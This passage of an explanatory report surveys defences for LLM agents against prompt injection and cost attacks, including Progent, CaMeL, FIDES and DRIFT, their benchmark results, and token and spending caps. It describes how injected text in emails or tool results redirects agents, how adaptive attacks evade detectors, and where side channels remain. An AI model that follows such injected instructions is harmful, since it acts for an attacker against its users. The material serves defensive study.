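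An attack designed for a particular defence would normally work at least as well as a generic one. The most likely explanation for the lower rate is that the new wording also made the agent less likely to follow the injected instructions, so the 2.6% may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The averages also include office tasks, such as email, in which no attack succeeded even without Progent. On the banking and Slack tasks alone, the average attack success rate was 38.7% without a defence, 6.4% with Progent, and 4.0% with Progent under the adaptive attack.

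Progent had much larger drawbacks in this test than in the original one. The share of user tasks that the agent completed while under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the rules and consider changing them after tool calls. These extra calls may be shorter than the agent's own, so the bill might not rise 15-fold. A better model would probably write better rules, but an operator who picks a small model to save money would probably spend some of the saving on updating the rules.

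In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test, using an automated adaptive attacker against ten defences. The attacker could see only whether each attempt succeeded. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more often against all five except Progent.

| Test | Agent's model | No defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
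|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | About 0.5% to 4.2% |
| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% (adaptive) | Near zero | 7.7% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | Not tested |

Progent stopped most attacks in every test, though not always nearly all of them. In the last test, on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, few attacks succeeded, but the GPT-4o agent completed only 6.7% of the tasks, compared with 53.3% without a defence. With more than 30 tools available and many steps to complete, the policy model often failed to grant the permissions the agent needed, and by the later steps Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. In Ma and colleagues' main tests, on AgentDojo's shorter tasks, the completion rate fell by at most seven percentage points.

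### Separating the planner from the reader

With Progent, the model that chooses the actions still reads the stranger's message. In April 2023, Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which divides the work between two models. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but never receives untrusted text. The other, the quarantined model, reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary code passes data between them.

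In the email service, the planner instructs the code to fetch three messages. The code stores them in a variable and returns only the variable's name to the planner. The planner then requests a summary of the variable's contents. The quarantined model reads the messages and writes a summary, which the code stores in a second variable. Finally, the planner instructs the code to send the contents of the second variable to Dana.

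The planner chose the recipient without reading the stranger's text. The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot send anything. If that model follows the instruction, the worst it can do is write a bad summary.

The design is awkward when the next action depends on what the messages contain. Suppose the user asks the service to add a meeting to the calendar if one of the emails proposes one. The planner must choose its next step based on whether such an email exists, but if it reads the emails to check, it is exposed to any instructions injected in them.

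### CaMeL: a plan, an interpreter, labels and a final check

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, is a stricter version of the dual-LLM pattern. It handles the email task in four stages.

**Plan.** The planner sees the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the whole task as a short program before anything fetches the mail:

```
emails  = read_emails(3)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise these", emails)
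send_email(to="Dana", body=summary)
```

CaMeL runs the program in a restricted interpreter, software that executes code line by line and accepts only a limited programming language and the approved tools. The stranger's message becomes part of the value called `emails`, but it cannot add a line to the program, and no line sends anything to the stranger.

The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value made from other values inherits their restrictions, so a summary of three emails carries the labels of all three.

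As a final check before any tool call with outside effects, ordinary code compares the labels with the operator's policy, then allows the call, blocks it or asks the user.

In the simple version of the task, the fixed program is enough to stop the stranger from choosing the recipient. The labels matter when the user asks the service to send the summary to "the address in the latest message". The program must then take the recipient from an email that the stranger may have written, so it can run exactly as planned and still produce a dangerous request. The final check can stop that call because the address is labelled as coming from a stranger's message.

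Narisetty and colleagues, summarising the CaMeL paper, report that with OpenAI's o3, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. None of the types of attack CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

This protection therefore raises the cost of every request, hostile or not. If the same ratios applied to the earlier example call, with 2,000 input and 500 output tokens, it would cost about $0.037 instead of $0.0135, and ten thousand such calls a day would cost about $374 instead of $135. An operator would also have to rebuild the agent around CaMeL's interpreter, whereas Progent can run as a separate program between an existing agent and its tools.

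### FIDES: following labels one step at a time

FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, also tracks labels but does not require a complete program in advance. The planner chooses one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and the code controls which results the planner sees.

Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted or untrusted, and anything made partly from untrusted data is also untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, x and y, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

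readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Dana may read one document, and Ben, Dana and Eli may read another, then only Ben and Dana may read a text based on both.

When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES puts it in a variable so that the planner's conversation stays trusted. The planner can have a quarantined model process the variable, or it can read the variable itself. If it reads an untrusted variable, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions from then on. In the email example, the planner can send a summary of the stranger's message that it hasn't read, because it chose the action and the recipient while its conversation was still trusted.

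FIDES can also handle the calendar task. The code restricts the quarantined model's answer about a proposed meeting to "yes" or "no". The planner can safely read the answer because neither word can carry an instruction. The stranger can still cause a wrong answer that leads the service to add an unwanted meeting, but cannot use the answer to tell the planner to send mail.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the restricted answers. The table shows how many attacks succeeded and the percentage of user tasks the agent completed without an attack. "Workspace" covers email, calendar and files.

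| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, policy checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policy checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policy checks stopped the attacks equally well on FIDES and the ordinary agent, but FIDES completed more tasks without breaking the rules. With the four groups weighted equally, the ordinary agent completed 84% of tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with checks. With GPT-4o, protection therefore reduced task completion by 34 percentage points in total, although the paper describes FIDES's loss of usefulness as modest. A stronger model, o1, handled the variables better and raised completion of the travel tasks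 from 41% to 68%.

Two choices in the test helped produce the zeros. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it, whereas an operator has no list of attacked fields and must guess where an attacker might write. They also excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, because the policy allowed them or they only changed the text of an answer. Those exclusions are reasonable in a test of whether the rules worked, but a user who receives a false answer would still consider the attack successful.

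### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

CaMeL's 77% depends heavily on the kind of task tested. Li and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of those six. On AgentDyn, where every task is of this kind, CaMeL completed none with any of the four models in the main comparison. No attack succeeded either, but that is weak evidence of security when the agent completed no tasks.

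The email service would have the same problem if the user asked it to do everything on the to-do list in Ana's latest message. CaMeL's planner must write its program before anyone has opened that message, so it cannot plan for what the list contains, whether that is a request for a phone number or for a bank transfer. DRIFT, which checks proposed changes to a plan while the agent works, completed between 11.7% and 36.7% of the AgentDyn tasks. That was the best result among the system-level defences, but it was well below the undefended agents with three of the four models. AgentDyn and DRIFT have the same lead author, who had some interest in showing that CaMeL's fixed plans are a weakness. The researchers also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, so the agents may have failed some tasks that they could have completed by asking the user a short question.

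Requests like this are the most dangerous for an undefended agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. With GPT-4o-mini and no defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified everything, 63.9% when the agent had to look up a detail such as an amount, and 87.5% when outside text determined the action. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, a newer system that tracks where values came from, the attack success rate stayed at or below 11% in every group, even under adaptive attack. Progent and DRIFT achieved this largely by limiting the agent to read-only tools on many tasks where outside text determined the action. This also prevents the agent from making changes that such tasks may require.

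An operator can avoid much of this conflict by offering narrower services. "Summarise three messages and send the result to Dana" needs only two tools and one recipient, and all the designs above can protect it. "Deal with my inbox" needs a long list of permissions, and nobody can predict which of them the agent will use properly.

### What a correct rule leaves open

If the server can send data out only through a function that rejects every address except Dana's, no wording in an email can make the server write to the stranger. Detectors and training cannot guarantee this. But the rule covers only the actions it describes, which leaves out several kinds of harm.

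The stranger may want Dana to receive a false summary, for example one that leaves out a complaint or changes a figure. The service then sends an ordinary message to the right person, and every rule allows it. CaMeL's goals exclude such attacks, and Progent does not cover them either. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy that also requires the text of a message to come from trusted sources, but a service with that policy could not send summaries of strangers' emails.

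Rules and labels can also be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write by hand. Label systems usually treat the user's own message as trusted, so they miss instructions in an email that the user has pasted in. Narisetty and colleagues add that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data without a label, so a developer who forgets a label creates a gap without seeing an error. In systems with several agents, an injection can also pass from one agent to another, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes. If the label doesn't travel with the text, the second agent may treat untrusted text as a trusted message from the first.

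A rule also needs something precise to check. An email function has a separate recipient field that a rule can check, but a coding agent may have a single function that runs any command the model writes. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the main principle of CaMeL to agents of that kind and tested them with five models. Neither adaptation measurably improved security. The researchers limit this finding to their adaptations, which did not include CaMeL's full interpreter, but it is a reason not to assume that AgentDojo's results carry over to agents with such powerful tools. Some tools may also bypass the check entirely. For example, when Progent runs as a separate program, it cannot intercept calls to functions built into the agent.

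A program can leak confidential information through its visible actions, even if it never sends that information to anyone. If it books a meeting room only when an email mentions a planned merger, anyone who can see the bookings may learn about the merger. Security researchers call this a side channel. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side channels in their own system. Costa and colleagues' proof for FIDES covers direct flows of data but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. Closing every such channel would require forbidding the agent from taking most visible actions after it has read anything confidential.

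Rules about recipients and permissions do not limit costs either. The stranger's message could make the quarantined model write a very long summary, which would pass the final check. Preventing that requires separate limits on tokens and spending.

### How hard anyone has tried to break them

Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in these systems comes mostly from tests against fixed attacks, as it did for detectors before adaptive attackers broke most of them. Code should hold up better, because an attacker can reword a message until a classifier misses it, but rewording doesn't change the result of comparing two addresses. Ma and colleagues' results support this. On GPT-4o-mini, adapting the attacks raised their success rate against the detector PIGuard from 0% to 28.0%, while CaMeL remained the most effective of the ten defences overall. However, CaMeL also reduced task completion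 the most on four of the five models.

The same results suggest that parts of a system that still rely on a model's judgement are easier to attack. DRIFT uses a model to look for instructions that conflict with the user's task. Adapting the attacks more than doubled their success rate against it on each of the three main models, for example from 2.6% to 6.4% on GPT-4o-mini. Progent's automatically written rules are a similar weak point when nobody reviews the updates. An operator with a narrow service can avoid this weakness by writing the rules by hand. Shi and colleagues found that manual rules could reduce attack success on ASB to zero.

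None of these attackers was especially strong. Ma and colleagues' attacker didn't know which defence it faced and had only six rounds of revision per target. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack on one small model. Neither study used human competitors like those in Nasr and colleagues' contest. Narisetty and colleagues most want to see tests of an attack that reaches a harmful goal using only actions the rules already permit.

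## Limits on tokens, turns and spending

Rules about permitted actions don't cap spending, so the operator also needs limits on tokens, calls and dollars. Enforcing these limits doesn't require recognising an attack. But token counts can't distinguish an attacker from a busy customer, so a limit low enough to stop an attacker may also interrupt legitimate use.

### Eight limits between the browser and the bill

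The table lists the limits in the order in which a request to the shop's support chat would meet them.

| Limit | What it bounds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Who can trigger paid calls | Fake accounts, and hostile text that reaches honest customers |
| Request and token rate limits | Use per minute | Slow, steady use |
| Input cap | Input cost of one call | Output, and the number of calls |
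| Output cap, including reasoning | Output cost of one call | Repeated calls |
| Turn cap | Number of calls in a session | New sessions, and the size of each call |
| Trimmed history | Cost of processing old results again | New text and output |
| Per-user budget | Total cost of one account | Large numbers of accounts |
| Spending cap for the whole service | The total bill, apart from delays in enforcement | Harm to customers when the service stops |

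Most of these limits run on the operator's own server, so only the limits the provider enforces can cap the cost of a stolen API key.

Requiring a login would have kept out the search crawler that cost Steven Yue about $600, but it does little against someone who can register accounts automatically. Rate limits slow such a person down, though even ten requests a minute add up to 14,400 a day. OWASP recommends a limit for each source of requests. The operator has to apply it on their own server, because all of their customers' traffic reaches the provider under one account.

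The provider's rate limits are far too high to serve as a budget. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute on Claude Sonnet 4.6 for organisations in its lowest standard tier. At that model's prices, used here for illustration, full use would cost $12 a minute, or $17,280 a day.

Those 2 million tokens don't include input read from the cache. In Anthropic's example, a customer who gets 80% of their input from the cache can process 10 million tokens a minute. The extra 8 million would add $2.40 a minute at a tenth of the normal price. In a long agent session, most of the input is old history read from the cache, so the limit would count very little of the repeated input that drives the cost.

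### What one account, or a thousand, can cost

Suppose the shop caps each call at 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The most a call can cost is then

8,000 × $3 / 1,000,000 + 1,000 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $0.024 + $0.015 = $0.039

That is nearly three times the cost of the ordinary 2,500-token call, so normal questions have plenty of room. An account limited to 20 calls a day can cost at most $0.78 a day. A thousand fake accounts, each staying within its limits, can cost $780 a day, or $23,400 in a 30-day month, unless a cap on the whole service stops them earlier.

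The calculation holds only if the input cap counts tokens instead of characters and covers everything the server sends, including the system prompt, tool definitions, history and retrieved documents. The daily limit also has to count model calls instead of customer messages. If one message can trigger five calls, 20 messages can cost $3.90 per account, or $3,900 across the thousand accounts. Tool fees, such as a cent per web search, are extra.

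The output cap must also cover reasoning tokens. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) warns that on some reasoning models, including OpenAI's o-series, providers bill for hidden reasoning that the ordinary output limit doesn't bound. In the OverThink experiments, o1 used an average of 7,150 reasoning tokens on one set of questions under attack. If the cap didn't cover those tokens, they would add $0.107 to the cost of the call, raising it from $0.039 to $0.146. An operator can check whether the cap covers reasoning by comparing it with the billed output tokens.

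If the cap includes reasoning, the model can use all 1,000 tokens before it starts its reply, so the operator pays for the reasoning and the customer gets no answer. Lowering the model's reasoning effort makes this less likely, but it also makes answers to hard questions somewhat worse.

### Reserving the money before the call

A program that adds up costs after each call detects an overrun only when the operator already owes the money. A safer program reserves the most a call could cost, refuses the call if the remaining budget is too small, and releases the unused part afterwards. For the ordinary call, the shop's server would reserve $0.039, spend $0.0135 and release $0.0255.

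Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of agents overrunning their budgets between 2023 and 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 software projects. Overruns don't require an attacker. A program that keeps retrying a failed step at a few cents per attempt can spend thousands of dollars before anyone notices. The reports are little help in estimating how common overruns are, because Khan searched specifically for them.

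Agents that run in parallel can overspend a shared budget. Suppose two agents have $0.50 left between them, and each wants to make a call that costs $0.40. If both check the budget before either records its spending, both calls go ahead and the total comes to $0.80. In Khan's test of this mistake, the agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. They exceeded it in none when a lock made the second agent wait until the first had reserved the money for its call.

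Khan built a Rust library that catches such mistakes before the program runs. A four-line Python counter kept a single agent within budget just as well, so most small operators don't need special software.

Reserving money for one call also makes it unavailable to others. The library's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Asking the provider for an exact token count removed almost all of the excess but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call. The running total can also be wrong if a customer closes the page partway through a reply, because some providers may then never report how many tokens the reply used.

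### Four checks against recorded attacks

Zhang and colleagues, who measured how tool results accumulate in an agent's history, also tested ways to stop them. Their program runs between the agent and the provider and makes four checks before each new call. They tried three settings, and the main limits were as follows:

| Check | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
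| Input tokens per turn | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Growth in input since the last call | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Tool-calling turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The growth check also has a relative test. If p₁ is the input of the first call and Δ the increase since the last one, the moderate setting raises an alert when

Δ > 10,000, or Δ > 3·p₁ and Δ > 2,000

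For the parcel question, p₁ was 1,750, so a courier result of more than about 5,250 tokens would trigger the check. An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens would have to grow by more than 10,000 in one step to trigger it.

The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at each of the three settings. The researchers ran the checks over token counts from earlier sessions without calling a model, so the attacks could not adapt. The same researchers had also designed both the attacks and the checks. The result shows that the limits would have cut those sessions short, but not that they would stop an attacker who can respond to them.

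The researchers then designed seven sequences with full knowledge of the moderate limits. None cost more than $0.105 before a check stopped the session. The extra half cent got through because the spending check acts only after a call has taken the total past $0.10. The overrun can be as large as the most expensive single call, which on GPT-6 Astra could include $6.40 of output. A $0.10 session limit therefore needs an output cap to keep spending close to $0.10.

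In live tests with real models, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and a provider's own size limit stopped the other two before the checks could act. In a separate live set-up, the checks blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary four-step tasks finish.

The moderate growth check raised false alarms in 2 of 1,050 harmless runs of ordinary tasks, both with very short first calls. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves, simulated the tool results and allowed no more than eight turns, so real traffic would probably include more unexpected cases. A simple ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped every attack in a smaller set and raised no false alarms, but it reacted later, after about 26% of the attack's cost on average, compared with 5% for a version of the growth check. An operator who wants something simple could start with the ceiling.

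### Limits that interrupt honest work

The moderate turn cap did much worse on long tasks. It interrupted all 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. Zhang and colleagues then changed the rule so that many turns in a row counted as a problem only if the history was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 and still stopped the recorded attacks. But they had designed it on those same workflows, so this result isn't an independent test. In a later run on 12 new workflows, with extra spending allowed as the agent made progress, the checks interrupted none, and the agent completed nine.

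A spending limit that is slightly too low can be wasteful. In another experiment, the researchers ran each of 24 workflows twice, once with a fixed limit of $0.10 and once with a limit that could rise to $0.16 after the host program verified the agent's progress. Each limit went first for half of the workflows.

| Limit per session | Tasks completed | Average cost per session | Cost per completed task |
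|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $0.10 | 13 of 24 | $0.099 | $0.183 |
| Rising to $0.16 with progress | 22 of 24 | $0.113 | $0.123 |

The fixed limit stopped nine sessions, each after nine of its ten steps. It made each session cheaper but each finished task about 50% more expensive. The researchers point out that the higher limit alone might explain the better completion rate, since they didn't test a fixed limit of $0.16. Either way, an operator should measure how much legitimate tasks cost before setting a limit.

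### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

An operator can also reduce the cost of a long session by changing what stays in its history. Zhang and colleagues compared three policies on 12 tasks, with models from two providers, Mistral and Groq. The first policy kept every tool result. The second deleted older results, leaving only a note of where each came from. The third used ordinary code, rather than another model call, to replace each older result with a short list of its facts.

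The cost columns cover tasks in which later results repeated the earlier facts, and they are scaled so that keeping everything costs 100. The last two columns cover tasks in which the agent needed facts that appeared only in earlier results.

| Older results | Cost, Mistral | Cost, Groq | Tasks completed, Mistral | Tasks completed, Groq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 100 | 100 | At least 10 of 12 | At least 10 of 12 |
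| Compressed | 77 | 83 | 10 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Deleted | 74 | 82 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

Deletion saved barely more than compression and ruined most of the tasks that depended on earlier results. These sessions had only three tool steps, and the savings should be larger in longer ones, where keeping everything makes the total input grow with the square of the number of calls.

The tasks suited compression well because they asked for sums, sorted lists and similar answers, so code could reliably pick out the relevant facts. It would be much harder for code to decide which sentences of a customer's complaint will matter six turns later. A model could write the summary instead, but the operator would pay for it, and an instruction hidden in the complaint could influence what the model kept.

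### Few tool developers set any limit

Tool developers seldom include such limits. Zhang and colleagues audited the full code of 95 randomly chosen public repositories for servers and connections that use MCP, the standard for connecting tools to models. Seventeen of them (18%) had at least one limit on size, rate, repetition or cost. Only one limited cost, and none had all four kinds of limit.

The audit covered only tools. The application that runs the agent may have its own limits, and an operator may set others in an unpublished configuration file, so the 18% doesn't measure how many services are protected. Still, an operator who connects a public tool shouldn't expect it to limit its own results. Khan found similar gaps in agent software, with 28 cases in which maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing and 14 requests to add one.

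### Limits on a self-hosted model

Li and colleagues tested several limits against ThinkTrap, the attack that draws long replies from short messages. They ran the models on their own servers and sent ten hostile requests a minute, a rate that a typical request limit allows.

On a small server with four older graphics cards, a cap of 1,024 output tokens barely reduced the slowdown, and a cap of 256 still left the service noticeably slower. Only a cap of 128 tokens kept the speed stable, which is too short for many useful answers.

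An output cap helps far more when the operator rents a model by the token. At the illustrative output price, ten replies a minute would cost about $7,080 a day if each reached the server's default maximum of 32,768 tokens. The 1,024-token cap that failed to protect the small server would reduce that to $221, a cut of 97%.

On a larger server with eight processors, Li and colleagues tried two other defences. Software that looked for repeated phrases in the replies worked for only a few dozen hostile requests, because the long replies varied their wording, and checking every reply slowed the service from the start. Scheduling by quota worked better. The server generated a fixed number of tokens for one request, such as 1,024, then moved that request to the back of the queue. This kept the service running when a single user attacked it, but legitimate users waited longer for long answers, and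 several attackers at once could still fill the queue. Scheduling doesn't reduce the number of tokens generated, so it limits other users' waits but doesn't lower a bill based on tokens.

### Alerts and hard caps at the providers

Provider-side controls matter most when someone steals a key. An alert sends a message and lets the calls continue, while a hard cap makes the provider refuse further calls. OpenAI's *Spend limits*, Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* and Google's *Billing*, which covers the Gemini API, describe both kinds of control or the delays in enforcing them. The hard caps in late 2026 were:

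| Provider | Hard cap | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly limit for an organisation or project, if the operator turns enforcement on | Spending can slightly exceed the limit |
| Anthropic | Monthly limit of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier | No automatic cap on custom contracts |
| Anthropic | A lower limit set by the operator, for the organisation or one workspace | The default workspace's limit may miss some usage |
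| Google Cloud | Monthly cap on one service in one project | Calls already running finish, and the customer pays any overrun |
| Google, Gemini API | Monthly cap on one project | Delay of about ten minutes; batch jobs and agent sessions can overrun |
| Google, Gemini API | Monthly limit on the billing account, from $250 to $100,000 or more | Stops every linked project |

Several of these caps are recent. Stephen and Babar (2026) announced Google's project caps in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* on 16 March, about a month after the developers in Mexico received their $82,314 bill. OpenAI's *Changelog* dates its hard limits to 22 July. In May 2024, Willison (2024) had welcomed similar OpenAI caps, which would reject requests once a project reached its monthly limit, because they made it safe to publish a demo that might go viral. Users in a later forum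 thread, *Project limits not being respected*, warned each other that a project budget did not stop spending. An operator who set an OpenAI budget before July should check that the hard limit is switched on.

The cost of a ten-minute delay depends on the rate of spending. The $82,314 bill built up over about two days, or roughly $29 a minute, so a project cap would have allowed about $290 of spending past the limit. The attacker who supplied Jet Night spent about $2,000 a minute, or $20,000 in ten minutes. Google tells customers to set a cap slightly below the most they can afford. One customer reports in the forum thread *~500$ in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* that spending reached €1,006.55 despite a €600 limit, though nobody else has confirmed the cause.

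If someone lifts a Google Cloud cap by hand after it triggers, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. An employee rushing to restore the service during an attack could therefore leave it without that cap until the next month. Providers set the automatic limits for each customer tier, so these may not match a customer's budget. Google's limits rise automatically as a customer spends more, and a small shop on Anthropic's top standard tier could owe $200,000 before the tier's limit stopped anything.

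None of these caps distinguishes between the shop's customers, so the operator has to write per-user budgets into their own server. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes a ready-made version for companies that give their staff access to Claude. It caps each developer's spending by day, week or month, and blocks their next request once they pass the limit.

### When an attacker uses up the budget on purpose

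The main objection to a spending cap is that it replaces a large bill with an outage. An attacker who only wants to hurt the shop may be just as satisfied with shutting down its support chat, and a low cap makes that easier. Kelly and colleagues raised the same problem for serverless computing. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can interrupt production traffic, and Google stops every project on a prepaid account at once when the balance reaches zero.

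Suppose the shop normally spends $135 a day and sets a monthly cap of $6,000. A thousand fake accounts add $780 a day, bringing the total to $915. The shop reaches its cap in under seven days, with about $5,100 of the money spent on the attack. If nobody raises the cap, the chat stays down for the other 23 days of the month.

With a daily cap of $200, the chat would stop after a little over five hours, when the attacker had cost the shop about $170. If the attack lasted all month, customers would lose the chat for just as large a share of the time, but the shop would discover the problem on the first day and the chat would restart at midnight. The providers' caps in the table are all monthly, so the operator has to build a daily one into the server.

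Separate budgets limit how much of the service one attacker can stop. The shop could divide its $200 into $150 for customers who have already placed an order and $50 for new accounts. If new accounts normally cost $35 a day, the fake ones would exhaust their budget in about an hour and a half. Genuine new visitors would lose the chat for the rest of the day, but existing customers could keep using it. To stop the whole service, the attacker would need hijacked customer accounts or fake ones with real purchases. This arrangement is less flexible than a single budget, because on a busy day one group may run out while the other has money left.

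An operator can also give each product its own project or workspace, with its own cap, so that a leaked key in a forgotten test project can't use up the money for the support chat. Anthropic recommends workspace limits for a similar reason. If an organisation can process 40,000 input tokens a minute, limiting one workspace to 30,000 leaves at least 10,000 for the rest. Separate caps only help if the products don't also share a limit that the attacker can reach. On the Gemini API, projects on the same billing account all stop when the account reaches its limit, so a critical service may need its own billing account.

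Per-user budgets can lock out innocent customers when the hostile text comes from someone else. If the courier's tracking system returns oversized results, every customer who asks about a parcel uses up their allowance, and the shop locks them out. An operator could also give each connected tool a token budget. Once the courier's results exceed it, the server stops calling that tool and tells customers that tracking is unavailable, but still answers questions about returns.

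OWASP recommends that services keep part of their function under heavy load. When the shop reaches a limit, it could show its help pages, let customers leave a message for staff, or switch to a cheaper model instead of returning an error page. On GPT-6 Luna, a call with the maximum 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens costs $0.0013, a thirtieth of the earlier figure, so an emergency budget of $50 would pay for about 38,000 calls. The cheaper model may give worse answers and follow injected instructions more often, so it should have fewer tools than the model it replaces.
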